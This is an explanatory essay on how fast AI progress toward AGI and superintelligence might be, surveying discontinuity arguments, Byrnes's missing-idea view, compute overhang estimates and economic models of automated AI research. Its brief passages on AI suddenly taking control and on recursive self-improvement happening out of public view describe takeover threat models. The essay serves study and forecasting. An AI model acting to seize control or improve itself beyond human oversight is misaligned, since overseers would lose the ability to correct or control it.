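AI Impacts examined a number of features that might make progress toward AGI jump, even if most technologies improve gradually. It found none of them a convincing reason to expect a jump, though it regards the question as open. It usually replies that many other technologies share the feature and very few of them jumped.

One argument for a sudden jump is that the first AGI may take years to develop but almost no work to copy, so there could soon be a huge number of AGIs. AI Impacts points out that all software is like this. Millions of people can install a better audio player, but most of them already have one that is only slightly worse. Copying an AGI would bring a jump only if the AGI was already far better than the systems it replaced. AI Impacts therefore thinks copying could amplify a jump but not create one.

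A related argument is that developers use the most computing power to search for a design, less to train a system with that design, and even less to run it. By the time they find a design for AGI, they might therefore have enough hardware to run a very large number of copies. For example, if a company trained an AGI on 100,000 chips and each copy needed ten chips to run, the same chips could run 10,000 copies as soon as training ended.

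AI Impacts replies, much as before, that those chips could already have been running thousands of copies of a slightly worse system. The argument could still work if the search suddenly found a design much better than usual, or if the first AGI design was already far better than other ways of doing the same work. AI Impacts is less confident about this argument than about the one on copying, and thinks it may have missed a stronger version.

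New technologies can also "start high", meaning that the first version already scores well on some measure. The first aeroplane didn't fly very far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a series of tiny flying machines before it. AGI might start high on an important measure because it is so novel, because fully developed AGI would be so powerful, or because there may be no such thing as poor-quality AGI.

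However, an aeroplane's wingspan matters much less than what people use the aeroplane for. AI Impacts argues that if a new ability is important, people have usually been pursuing the same end by other means. An AGI that suddenly transformed the economy would also cause a jump in how well people could turn resources into profit, which they have been improving for centuries. The claim that AGI would start at a high level therefore doesn't explain why a jump should occur in AI when such jumps are rare elsewhere. Humans also show that general intelligence can exist well below the best possible level. A counterexample would strengthen the argument for a jump, as would historical evidence that technologies which later became very valuable tended to start at a high level.

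### Uneven skills and the last human step

AI may improve at different skills at different rates. A self-driving car must be good enough at every part of driving before it can drive alone, and by then it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore improve suddenly when such cars replace human drivers. The first AGI might likewise be far better than humans at many things, because an AI wouldn't count as AGI until its weakest skill reached human level.

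AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are still rare. People can also use the machine's strong skills before it can do the whole job. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. But some skills are hard to use separately. For example, a human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

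This exception could matter more the faster AI works. Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as a person. If it does 99% of a job and a person does the rest, the job gets done about 50 times as fast as before. Automating the last 1% raises this to 100 times, which only doubles the speed. But if AI works 10,000 times as fast as a person, automating the last 1% raises the speed from about 99 times the original to 10,000 times, an increase of about 100-fold.

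AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if it had overlooked similar jumps in other technologies, or if there were reasons to expect a stronger effect with AGI. AI's great speed advantage may be such a reason. Still, developers will have a strong incentive to shrink the human share of the work from 1% to 0.1% before removing it entirely, which would break the jump into smaller steps. This works only for jobs where people can gradually check less of the result.

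### Thresholds and the price of a fast gun

Steady technical progress can suddenly change how valuable a technology is. A boat that gradually improves will eventually be able to reach the next island, but a boat that can get only nine-tenths of the way is not worth nine-tenths as much. AI could likewise improve smoothly and then suddenly become valuable.

AI Impacts thinks that investment should smooth out such jumps in value. In its example, a gun that fires bullets at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires them at just under that speed, and today's guns reach only 100 metres a second. Manufacturers would build the faster gun as soon as it cost less than the enormous amount buyers would pay, rather than wait for it to become cheap.

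Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and is worth $110 to its buyer, while the fast gun would be worth $11,000. If manufacturers first sell the fast gun for $10,500, the buyer gets $1.05 of value per dollar spent, compared with $1.10 for the ordinary gun. The speed of guns has jumped fivefold, but their value for money rises only later, as the price falls to $5,000, then $1,000, and so on.

The same should happen with AI if developers can foresee a valuable threshold and reach it early by spending more. They might first automate a job with so much computing power that it costs nearly as much as a human worker, then gradually reduce the cost. But if nobody expected the threshold, or a new method reached it at once for $200, the value per dollar spent would jump from $1.10 to $55. AI Impacts admits that its argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Even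 if such jumps in value were common, it would still want a reason to expect one from AGI in particular.

Competition with humans might be that reason. Human labour is important almost everywhere, so AI that went from slightly worse than people to slightly better could suddenly become useful across the economy. AI Impacts replies that people differ greatly in skill and that AI's strengths vary by task, so it would pass different people at different jobs at different times. The argument would still hold if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

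Recent progress in mathematics is the best evidence for a threshold of this kind. OpenAI's models began to solve many open problems only after a moderate fall in their pretraining loss. If Christiano is right about October, the results then came far faster than anyone was used to. But mathematics is only one field, and people can often check its answers easily. In jobs where mistakes are serious or hard to see, AI may have to be considerably better than people before anyone relies on it.

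### Yudkowsky's replies

In 2021, Yudkowsky objected mainly to the fourth step of Christiano's argument. He argued that a weaker system may well come first but fall below the threshold at which it matters, in which case it would do nothing to prepare the world for the stronger one.

A nuclear chain reaction shows how a small difference can have a large effect. The reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If it starts with a million neutrons and each produces 0.99 new ones, only about 43 are left after 1,000 generations. If each produces 1.01, there are about 21 billion. Similarly, AI that can nearly sustain its own improvement might achieve little compared with AI that just manages it.

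Christiano's argument therefore requires that a weaker system come first and that it be useful. Language models are already useful, which is evidence for his view, but only if they are weaker versions of whatever becomes AGI.

Around 2023, Christiano tried to turn this evidence into a calculation based on AI revenue. On the slow view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they could be earning much less. He assumed that, on the fast view, a takeoff is equally likely during each of the six tenfold increases in revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion. Once revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six increases are over and a third of the fast view's probability is ruled out, so the odds of the slow view relative to the fast one rise by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, they would have risen by a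 factor of 3.

Steven Byrnes rejected the calculation because he doesn't think language models are early forms of AGI. He argued that expecting a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much they will earn. If he is right, even a very large AI industry would be weak evidence about what happens when someone builds a different kind of system. Christiano replied that expecting a fast takeoff does have implications for earnings, because if AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, the takeoff is slow. They disagree largely about whether AGI will develop from today's systems.

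Yudkowsky also argued that regulation could delay AI's economic effects until very late. AI might be able to design houses and diagnose patients, but output will barely change if the law requires an architect or a doctor. He expected growth to stay at ordinary rates until AI suddenly took control, and Christiano's four-year doubling never to happen. This is a good objection to using world output as a warning, but a weaker argument for a technical jump, because people could still see what the systems could do, and many industries, such as software, have few rules of this kind.

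### Google DeepMind's working assumption

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The paper supports this assumption by noting that large jumps are rare in the history of technology and that AI has improved fairly steadily as its inputs have grown.

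The assumption that abilities grow continuously also has a practical purpose. If it holds, researchers can test a safety method on today's models and fix its failures before they need it for slightly stronger ones. Success on today's models would be much weaker evidence that the method works on stronger ones if abilities jumped. This makes continuity convenient to assume, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

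Google DeepMind assumes that AI progress is gradual relative to inputs such as research effort, not relative to time. If automated researchers multiplied that effort tenfold, AI could improve very quickly without violating the assumption, and the paper explicitly allows for that possibility. This distinction is also the best way to reconcile Christiano's old and new views, since AI could pass through every intermediate level of ability but spend only weeks at each.

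### What gradualism needs

Gradualism is most plausible when many developers compete, because a developer that holds back a weaker system risks losing customers to its rivals. A single developer could keep a weaker system to itself until it had a much stronger one. Several companies now compete to build the best language models, but a company that pursued a different method in secret, as Sutskever's may be doing, could have no close rivals.

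Heavy investment is also necessary, because the gun manufacturers smooth out the jump only if they can pay for early, expensive versions. AI companies spend enough in total, but most of the money goes to improving current methods. A neglected method could still surprise everyone, because nobody would have paid for its early versions.

The intermediate systems must also reach users, which is now harder to assume. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic has three internal models better than any the public has seen. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. If companies find their best models more valuable for research than for sale, those models may speed up AI progress without first changing the rest of the economy. Patel also asked Christiano why AI revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that the pace of progress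 had doubled. Gradualists would expect revenue growth and AI progress to speed up together, at least roughly.

People also need time to use the intermediate systems. If progress became twice as fast, a model that would have come two years before a much stronger one would come only one year before it. If AI made ten years of progress in one, a possibility thezvi takes from Christiano's interview, the gap would be about ten weeks. The weaker model would still come first, but most businesses would barely have begun to use it.

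## The view that one missing idea could bring a sudden jump

If AGI depends on one compact idea that nobody has had yet, the weaker systems that gradualists expect might be worth almost nothing. An obscure project that found the idea could then build AI far beyond human ability within a couple of years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this scenario famous. In the classic version, a small team writes a program that improves itself and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. Steven Byrnes defended much of this scenario in a 2025 essay. He estimated that over 95% of people working on AI safety instead expected language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Byrnes doesn't think the jump requires self-improvement. He argues that by the time AI can do excellent AI research, it will also be able to do almost everything else, so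 the important step will already have happened.

### Apes, brain size and a single algorithm

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and evolution had little time to change the human brain after the two lines split. Yet only humans farm, do physics and build rockets. If a small change in the brain made such a difference, a small change in an AI program might too.

AI Impacts replies that evolution favoured animals that did well physically and socially in the short term, not animals that could do physics or build rockets. By that standard, early humans may not have been much better than other apes. AI developers do aim at abilities like science. AI Impacts infers that anyone who aimed at them could make a mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain that did what humans do, only somewhat worse. It also suspects that humans owe much of their success to groups rather than individual intelligence,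 since language lets each person use what thousands of others have discovered.

This is a good reply to the claim that abilities jump at some level of intelligence, but it does less to explain why a brain that evolved on the savannah can do physics at all. Byrnes takes our ability to do physics as a sign that the brain has a very general way of learning rather than a large set of special skills.

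The argument from brain size is that bigger brains seem to bring disproportionate gains. Among people, brain size correlates with intelligence, and fairly small differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some achievements, such as developing new theories in physics. Computers can vary in size far more than brains. But if extra hardware brings such large gains, developers will already be using a lot of it by the time they get near AGI. AI Impacts therefore thinks hardware could bring a jump only if developers suddenly became able to use it, for example because somebody found a new algorithm.

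Much depends on whether one simple learning algorithm accounts for most of intelligence. If it does, researchers might find it in a single step. Evolution seems to have produced it fairly quickly, and some people suspect that the kinds of thinking needed to play the board game Go would also be enough for much other intellectual work. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple and very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps.

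Byrnes offers the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as evidence that intelligence is simple. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks it starts with random connections and learns everything from vision to language in more or less the same way. The instructions for building it must also fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body.

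Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, doubts that a simple core can be developed quickly. The core of a modern language model would fit in a guide of about 30 pages, he says, but getting from there to today's models took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is much more complex than a language model. Another reader suggested that language models do roughly what the cortex does, building a large predictive model of the world, but lack an equivalent of the deeper brain regions. If so, AGI might be a language model with some additions. Neuroscientists can't settle the matter yet, because they have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works.

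Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He grants that people rarely overlook very profitable ideas for long, but he mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that has long carried a million-dollar prize, and whose proof might turn out to be elegant. The suitcase is a poor comparison, since nobody was spending billions on improving luggage. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, because it has remained unsolved despite great effort and we still don't know how complicated the answer is.

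### Why it might look useless until late

Language models learn by imitating human text, so they become useful early and companies can sell each new version. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn more like AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that started with random moves and learned board games by playing against itself. Such a system starts with no skill and is worse than a competent person for a long time. But since it isn't copying people, there is no particular reason for its progress to stop at their level.

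He gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a new sign language with its own grammar. He argues that a language model trained on text without grammar wouldn't start producing grammatical sentences. One reader objected that in 2017 Mordatch and Abbeel trained groups of simulated agents that invented simple symbols with meanings without seeing any human language. That suggests ordinary neural networks can also go beyond imitation when their training requires it.

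A new method would also have to compete with language models. Researchers might admire it, but few people would pay for it until it could do something language models couldn't. As language models improve, that standard rises, so the new method would be closer to completion by the time people noticed it. But better language models would also make the jump smaller, because the new system would have less of a lead over what people were already using.

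Byrnes thinks very little work would remain once the new method was clearly relevant to AGI. Every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would already have stopped the system from using language and doing useful intellectual work. Once a system could do those things, developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, copy it and let the copies share what they learned. Researchers could also look for more tricks in roughly 100,000 existing papers about the brain.

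He estimates the remaining work at 0 to 30 person-years, which a team of 15 could do in at most two years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about the automation of AI research, puts it at millions of person-years. Even one million would take 10,000 human researchers a century.

A small group could do this work if it also needed few computer chips. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system. Christiano finds this implausible because AI projects now cost billions of dollars and giant projects increasingly produce the important results. Christiano's description is true of language models, but Byrnes is predicting a method that wouldn't depend on scale in the same way.

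In the 2025 essay, he expects the new method to go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to reaching superintelligence in zero to two years. In the earlier *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he thought it plausible, meaning a chance of over 25%, that widely used industrial systems would follow less than ten years after people understood the brain's algorithm. He allowed perhaps three to six of those years for developing software, specialised chips and a trained workforce. The two estimates are compatible if most of this preparation happens while the method still looks unimportant, though a method with its own chips and trained workforce would be hard to overlook.

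In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the missing idea would probably come between 2030 and 2050. That range roughly covers the central forecasts for AGI from Metaculus and the expert panel. His view therefore implies a sudden arrival, but only the early part of his range would be much sooner than expected.

### Could a new method be mixed with language models?

Greenblatt's main objection is that the new method would also have weaker versions, which developers could combine with language models. A system that learned continually but knew little could start from a model that already knew a lot. Its benefits would then appear as faster improvement in existing products. He expects the change to take six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

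Byrnes doubts that the two would mix well. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A component that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would hinder her learning. Byrnes accepts that learning to predict what Bob would say could help, but distinguishes this from automatically saying it oneself. Greenblatt replies that humans learn a lot from other people's behaviour, whatever one calls it, and that a machine could do this with far more data than any person sees. Developers would only have to find some way to use human data, even if the brain doesn't use it that way. Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because making the combination work would be very profitable.

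A related objection is that evolution improves brains through small changes, most of which have to be useful when they appear. The human brain should therefore contain many separately useful innovations, and researchers could benefit from copying only some of them. Another reader replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may find that nothing works until the last part is in place. The same may be true of the brain, although researchers can adapt each part to the machines they already have.

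Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill in chess and Go, and earlier Go programs that used human games and rules of thumb were already quite strong. He measures skill in standard deviations, a unit based on how much players typically differ from the average. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. From the AlphaZero family of programs, he estimates that ten times the computing power adds 2 to 4 standard deviations, so closing the gap of 5.5 would take roughly 30 to 300 times the computing power.

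For AI near the level of the best humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that held over the whole gap:

5.5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4.6 tenfold increases, or about 40,000 times the computing power

A developer with 1,000 times the computing power needed to reach the level of a skilled human could cross the gap at once under the first estimate, but not under the second. Under the second estimate, better algorithms could make up the difference, but it is unclear how quickly they would come.

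The history of language models gives some evidence. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They ran small experiments with and without the period's main innovations and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other innovations in the literature add less than another tenfold. Their research group's summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the total gain to innovations that help more as computing power grows.

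In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes says he thinks that, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, improvements to the core learning method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He takes this as modest support for his view, because if researchers usually get close to the limit of a new method quickly, there may be no long series of improvements to slow down a jump. He admits that the evidence is not strong and that he has never trained a language model himself. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also finds weak evidence here that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

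Innovations whose benefits depend on scale partly support the missing-idea view and partly weaken it. A new method might work poorly in a small experiment but very well in a large one, which would help explain why everyone had overlooked it. But then a small group with ten chips might never find out how good it was.

### The compute overhang

A compute overhang is existing computing power that a new method could use immediately. If AGI requires a new idea but little computing power, the overhang could already be enormous.

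A reader of Byrnes's essay put the computation in one human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and estimated that buying that much cost about $200,000 in 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, the largest known training run as of September 2025. The ratio is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 × 10²³ ≈ 1,700

If a new method learned as efficiently as a brain, the same chips could have given each of 1,700 systems a human lifetime of learning. As with copying in general, this would cause a sudden jump only if the new method were far better than what the chips were already running.

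The brain figure is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it. The method he trusts most counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons, and guesses how many computer operations each signal is worth:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals a second) × (1 to 100 operations per signal) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second

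Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so his figures give these totals:

| Operations a second | Operations in 30 years | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times less |
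| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times less |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times more |

The overhang disappears if a brain performs more than about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used estimates hundreds of times higher.

An artificial system might also learn less efficiently than a brain. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra started from 10²⁴ operations and multiplied by about 1,000, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts. That gives 10²⁷, twice the figure for Grok 4. She gave this method only 5% of the weight in her report. One reason was that several companies could already have afforded such a training run, and none had produced transformative AI.

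Byrnes replies that companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into computer operations. A direct version of the brain's method might need far less computing than a simulation of its neurons. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming graphics card of 2023 could run human-level AGI at human speed, after a few years of software improvements. Yudkowsky goes further and wouldn't be surprised if people eventually fitted AGI onto a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years.

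Byrnes also expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new system would need at most 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips that each did 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform that many operations in about 23 days.

These low figures have two practical problems. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that a graphics card reaches top speed only when multiplying large, full tables of numbers. Only a small fraction of the brain's synapses carry a signal at any moment, so a program that worked the same way might use the card very inefficiently. The second problem is memory. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for the card.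 After considering a man who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit. He still stands by the 75%, but the case for a single gaming card is clearly weaker than the case for an overhang in large data centres.

### What this route needs

Five things must be true for a missing idea to bring AGI suddenly and without warning:

1. The idea exists. The human brain shows that a physical system can learn in ways that language models don't yet match, but not that the difference comes from one idea. Nobody can confirm this before finding it. If language models reached AGI first, the question would hardly matter.

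2. The idea is simple enough for a few people to turn into a working system. Neuroscience could test this in part, since a correct theory of the cortex should produce simulations that learn as the cortex does. So far such simulations are toys. Publishing a successful one would also give the idea away.

3. It needs no more computing power than already exists. This is the easiest condition to check, because outsiders can estimate the size of data centres and training runs, while better measurements of the brain could narrow the range of what AGI might need. The very first version could still need much more. Byrnes's own biggest doubt is that researchers will miss an important principle of the brain and compensate with brute force.

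4. Its weak versions are unimpressive. Researchers can test the early versions of any method they know about, alone and in combination with language models. They can't test a method that nobody has proposed, and a poor result in a small experiment doesn't rule out a good one at a larger scale.

5. No one sees it coming. Heavy investment or a rush of researchers into a new method would show that this condition had failed, but a quiet period would prove little. It is also harder to meet if AI systems do much of the searching. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, but they have since solved open problems in mathematics. If they found the missing idea themselves, the companies that own them would probably be the first to know.

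## The view that automated AI research could bring the jump

AGI could arrive early without any single breakthrough if AI took over the work of improving AI. Researchers at AI companies write code, run experiments and look for ways to get more ability out of the same chips. If AI did this work, each better model would also be better at research and could help build the next one sooner, creating a software feedback loop. This loop could run quickly because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

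### From I. J. Good to the AI Futures Project

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a machine better than itself, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion might not follow, because even fully automated research can slow down if every improvement is much harder to find than the last.

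Tom Davidson published one of the first formal models of the loop in 2023. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued from data on past progress that the loop could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought published that paper as well as Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). One reader of the second paper complained that half the inputs to its estimate of how steeply progress would rise were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader didn't object to crude estimates, but worried that people would mistake formal presentation for evidence, which is a risk with every model of this kind.

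The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, models the process in stages. First, an AI system called the Automated Coder takes over all the coding at a leading company, while people still choose the experiments. AI then acquires research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. This leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research from the best humans. The next milestones are AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work, which is roughly AGI, and then superintelligence. The model treats taste separately because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and a company with good taste learns more from each one.

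### When the loop speeds up

Most of these models start from an equation that economists use for innovation. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much a developer can do with a fixed set of chips, and let R be research effort:

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time software doubles, the same researchers make progress about 29% more slowly.

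As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, R rises with S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ · S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, the pace stays the same, and if r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

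The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | the same | 5 years | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times | 8.3 years | no limit |

In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 7.5 years:

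6 months ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 90 months

Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop applying before then. Even while it applies, an r above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that progress accelerates fast. Here, after ten doublings, software is about 1,000 times as good, but the pace has only doubled. The loop has saved about 15 months compared with steady progress.

The speed depends on the difference between λ and β, which r doesn't show. If both exponents in the first row were twice as large, r would still be 1.2, but all the doublings together would take less than four years.

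Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the form of the equation also affects the result. In the usual model, S appears as a power, so any acceleration must end in infinity at a particular date. If S instead grows in proportion to S·log(S), its growth is still explosive but never reaches infinity. A quantity that rises from 10 to 100 in one period would reach 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after that. Ord also notes that the usual model describes an explosion of labour, since AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Developers could increase both their number and their intelligence, so he considers the model something of a lower bound.

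### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent case for taking the loop seriously. It appeared on September 28, 2026, and Olson (2026) reported it for Axios the same day in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote the paper with OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

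They begin with the number of AI researchers that a company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks that lasted up to a working day:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

The number of tokens per day of work could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on this work, leaving none for customers.

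For r, they rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software has recently been making training more efficient. The pace has increased tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, and they add up nine to be safe:

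4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They say this would happen if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way.

The value of λ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that the speed would at most double (λ is at most 1), because researchers get in each other's way. One possible explanation is that the estimates count gains from growing computing power as the work of researchers. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead of 17 months.

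Chan and colleagues acknowledge that past growth in computing power probably makes r look too high. They list several other problems with the estimates:

- Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field. If the field is too narrow, the count leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to its progress.
- The estimates measure how efficiently developers can train models, but the number of AI researchers depends more directly on how efficiently they can run them.
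- Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make r higher.
- Great numbers of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. In that case, more intelligent AI would help more than the equation suggests.
- Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion.

Ho and Whitfill similarly find the loop hard to rule out, but they say their data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect. The estimates are much better evidence that r could be above 1 than that it actually is above 1.

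### Experiments, training time and judgement

Some parts of AI research may not speed up much, and these parts can hold back the rest. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

If AI does 80% of the research work ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast, and the remaining 20% of the work takes up 71% of the time. Making AI infinitely fast at its share would raise the total speedup only to 5 times. Automating 95% of the work at the same tenfold speed would help more, making the process 6.9 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this distinction between AI's speed and its share of the work to a model of AI improving AI. In that model, the tasks AI can't do eventually limit the gains from better efficiency alone, so AI also has to learn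 to do a growing share of the research.

**Computing power for experiments** may be the most important bottleneck, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a company that runs more of them has fewer chips left for experiments.

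How much automated research would speed up AI progress depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much research labour but can run no more experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of both, the extra labour doesn't speed up progress. If progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, it becomes 10 times as fast. If either can fully replace the other and they start out equally important, progress becomes about 50 times as fast.

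People disagree about which case is closest to the truth. Researchers with more time could plan experiments better, find mistakes before running them, and learn more from small ones, as they already do with scaling laws. But some ideas work only at a large scale. If useful experiments have to grow along with the biggest models, more efficient software doesn't let a company run more of them. Doubling efficiency halves the cost of an experiment of a given size, but it also lets the company build a bigger model, which then requires bigger experiments.

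The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces computing power by studying what happened as their relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software loop can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments must grow that way.

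The discoveries themselves may also need more chips to be useful, like the past innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found to help more at larger scales. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, ability equals computing power multiplied by the level of algorithms, but raising algorithms above the level of computing power adds nothing. With 100 units of computing power, raising the algorithms from 10 to 100 units increases ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising them further to 1,000 changes nothing until the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many innovations that need more chips because they knew computing power was growing, and that they might look for other kinds if it stopped.

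**Training time** limits how quickly one generation of models can produce the next. The largest training runs can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so developers couldn't train a new model from scratch for each doubling in the usual way. They might instead keep improving the same model after pretraining, or shorten training with better methods. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go.

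Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time needed to go once around the loop. He shows that progress can't approach infinity at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, progress could still be very fast if each generation brought a larger improvement than the one before. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

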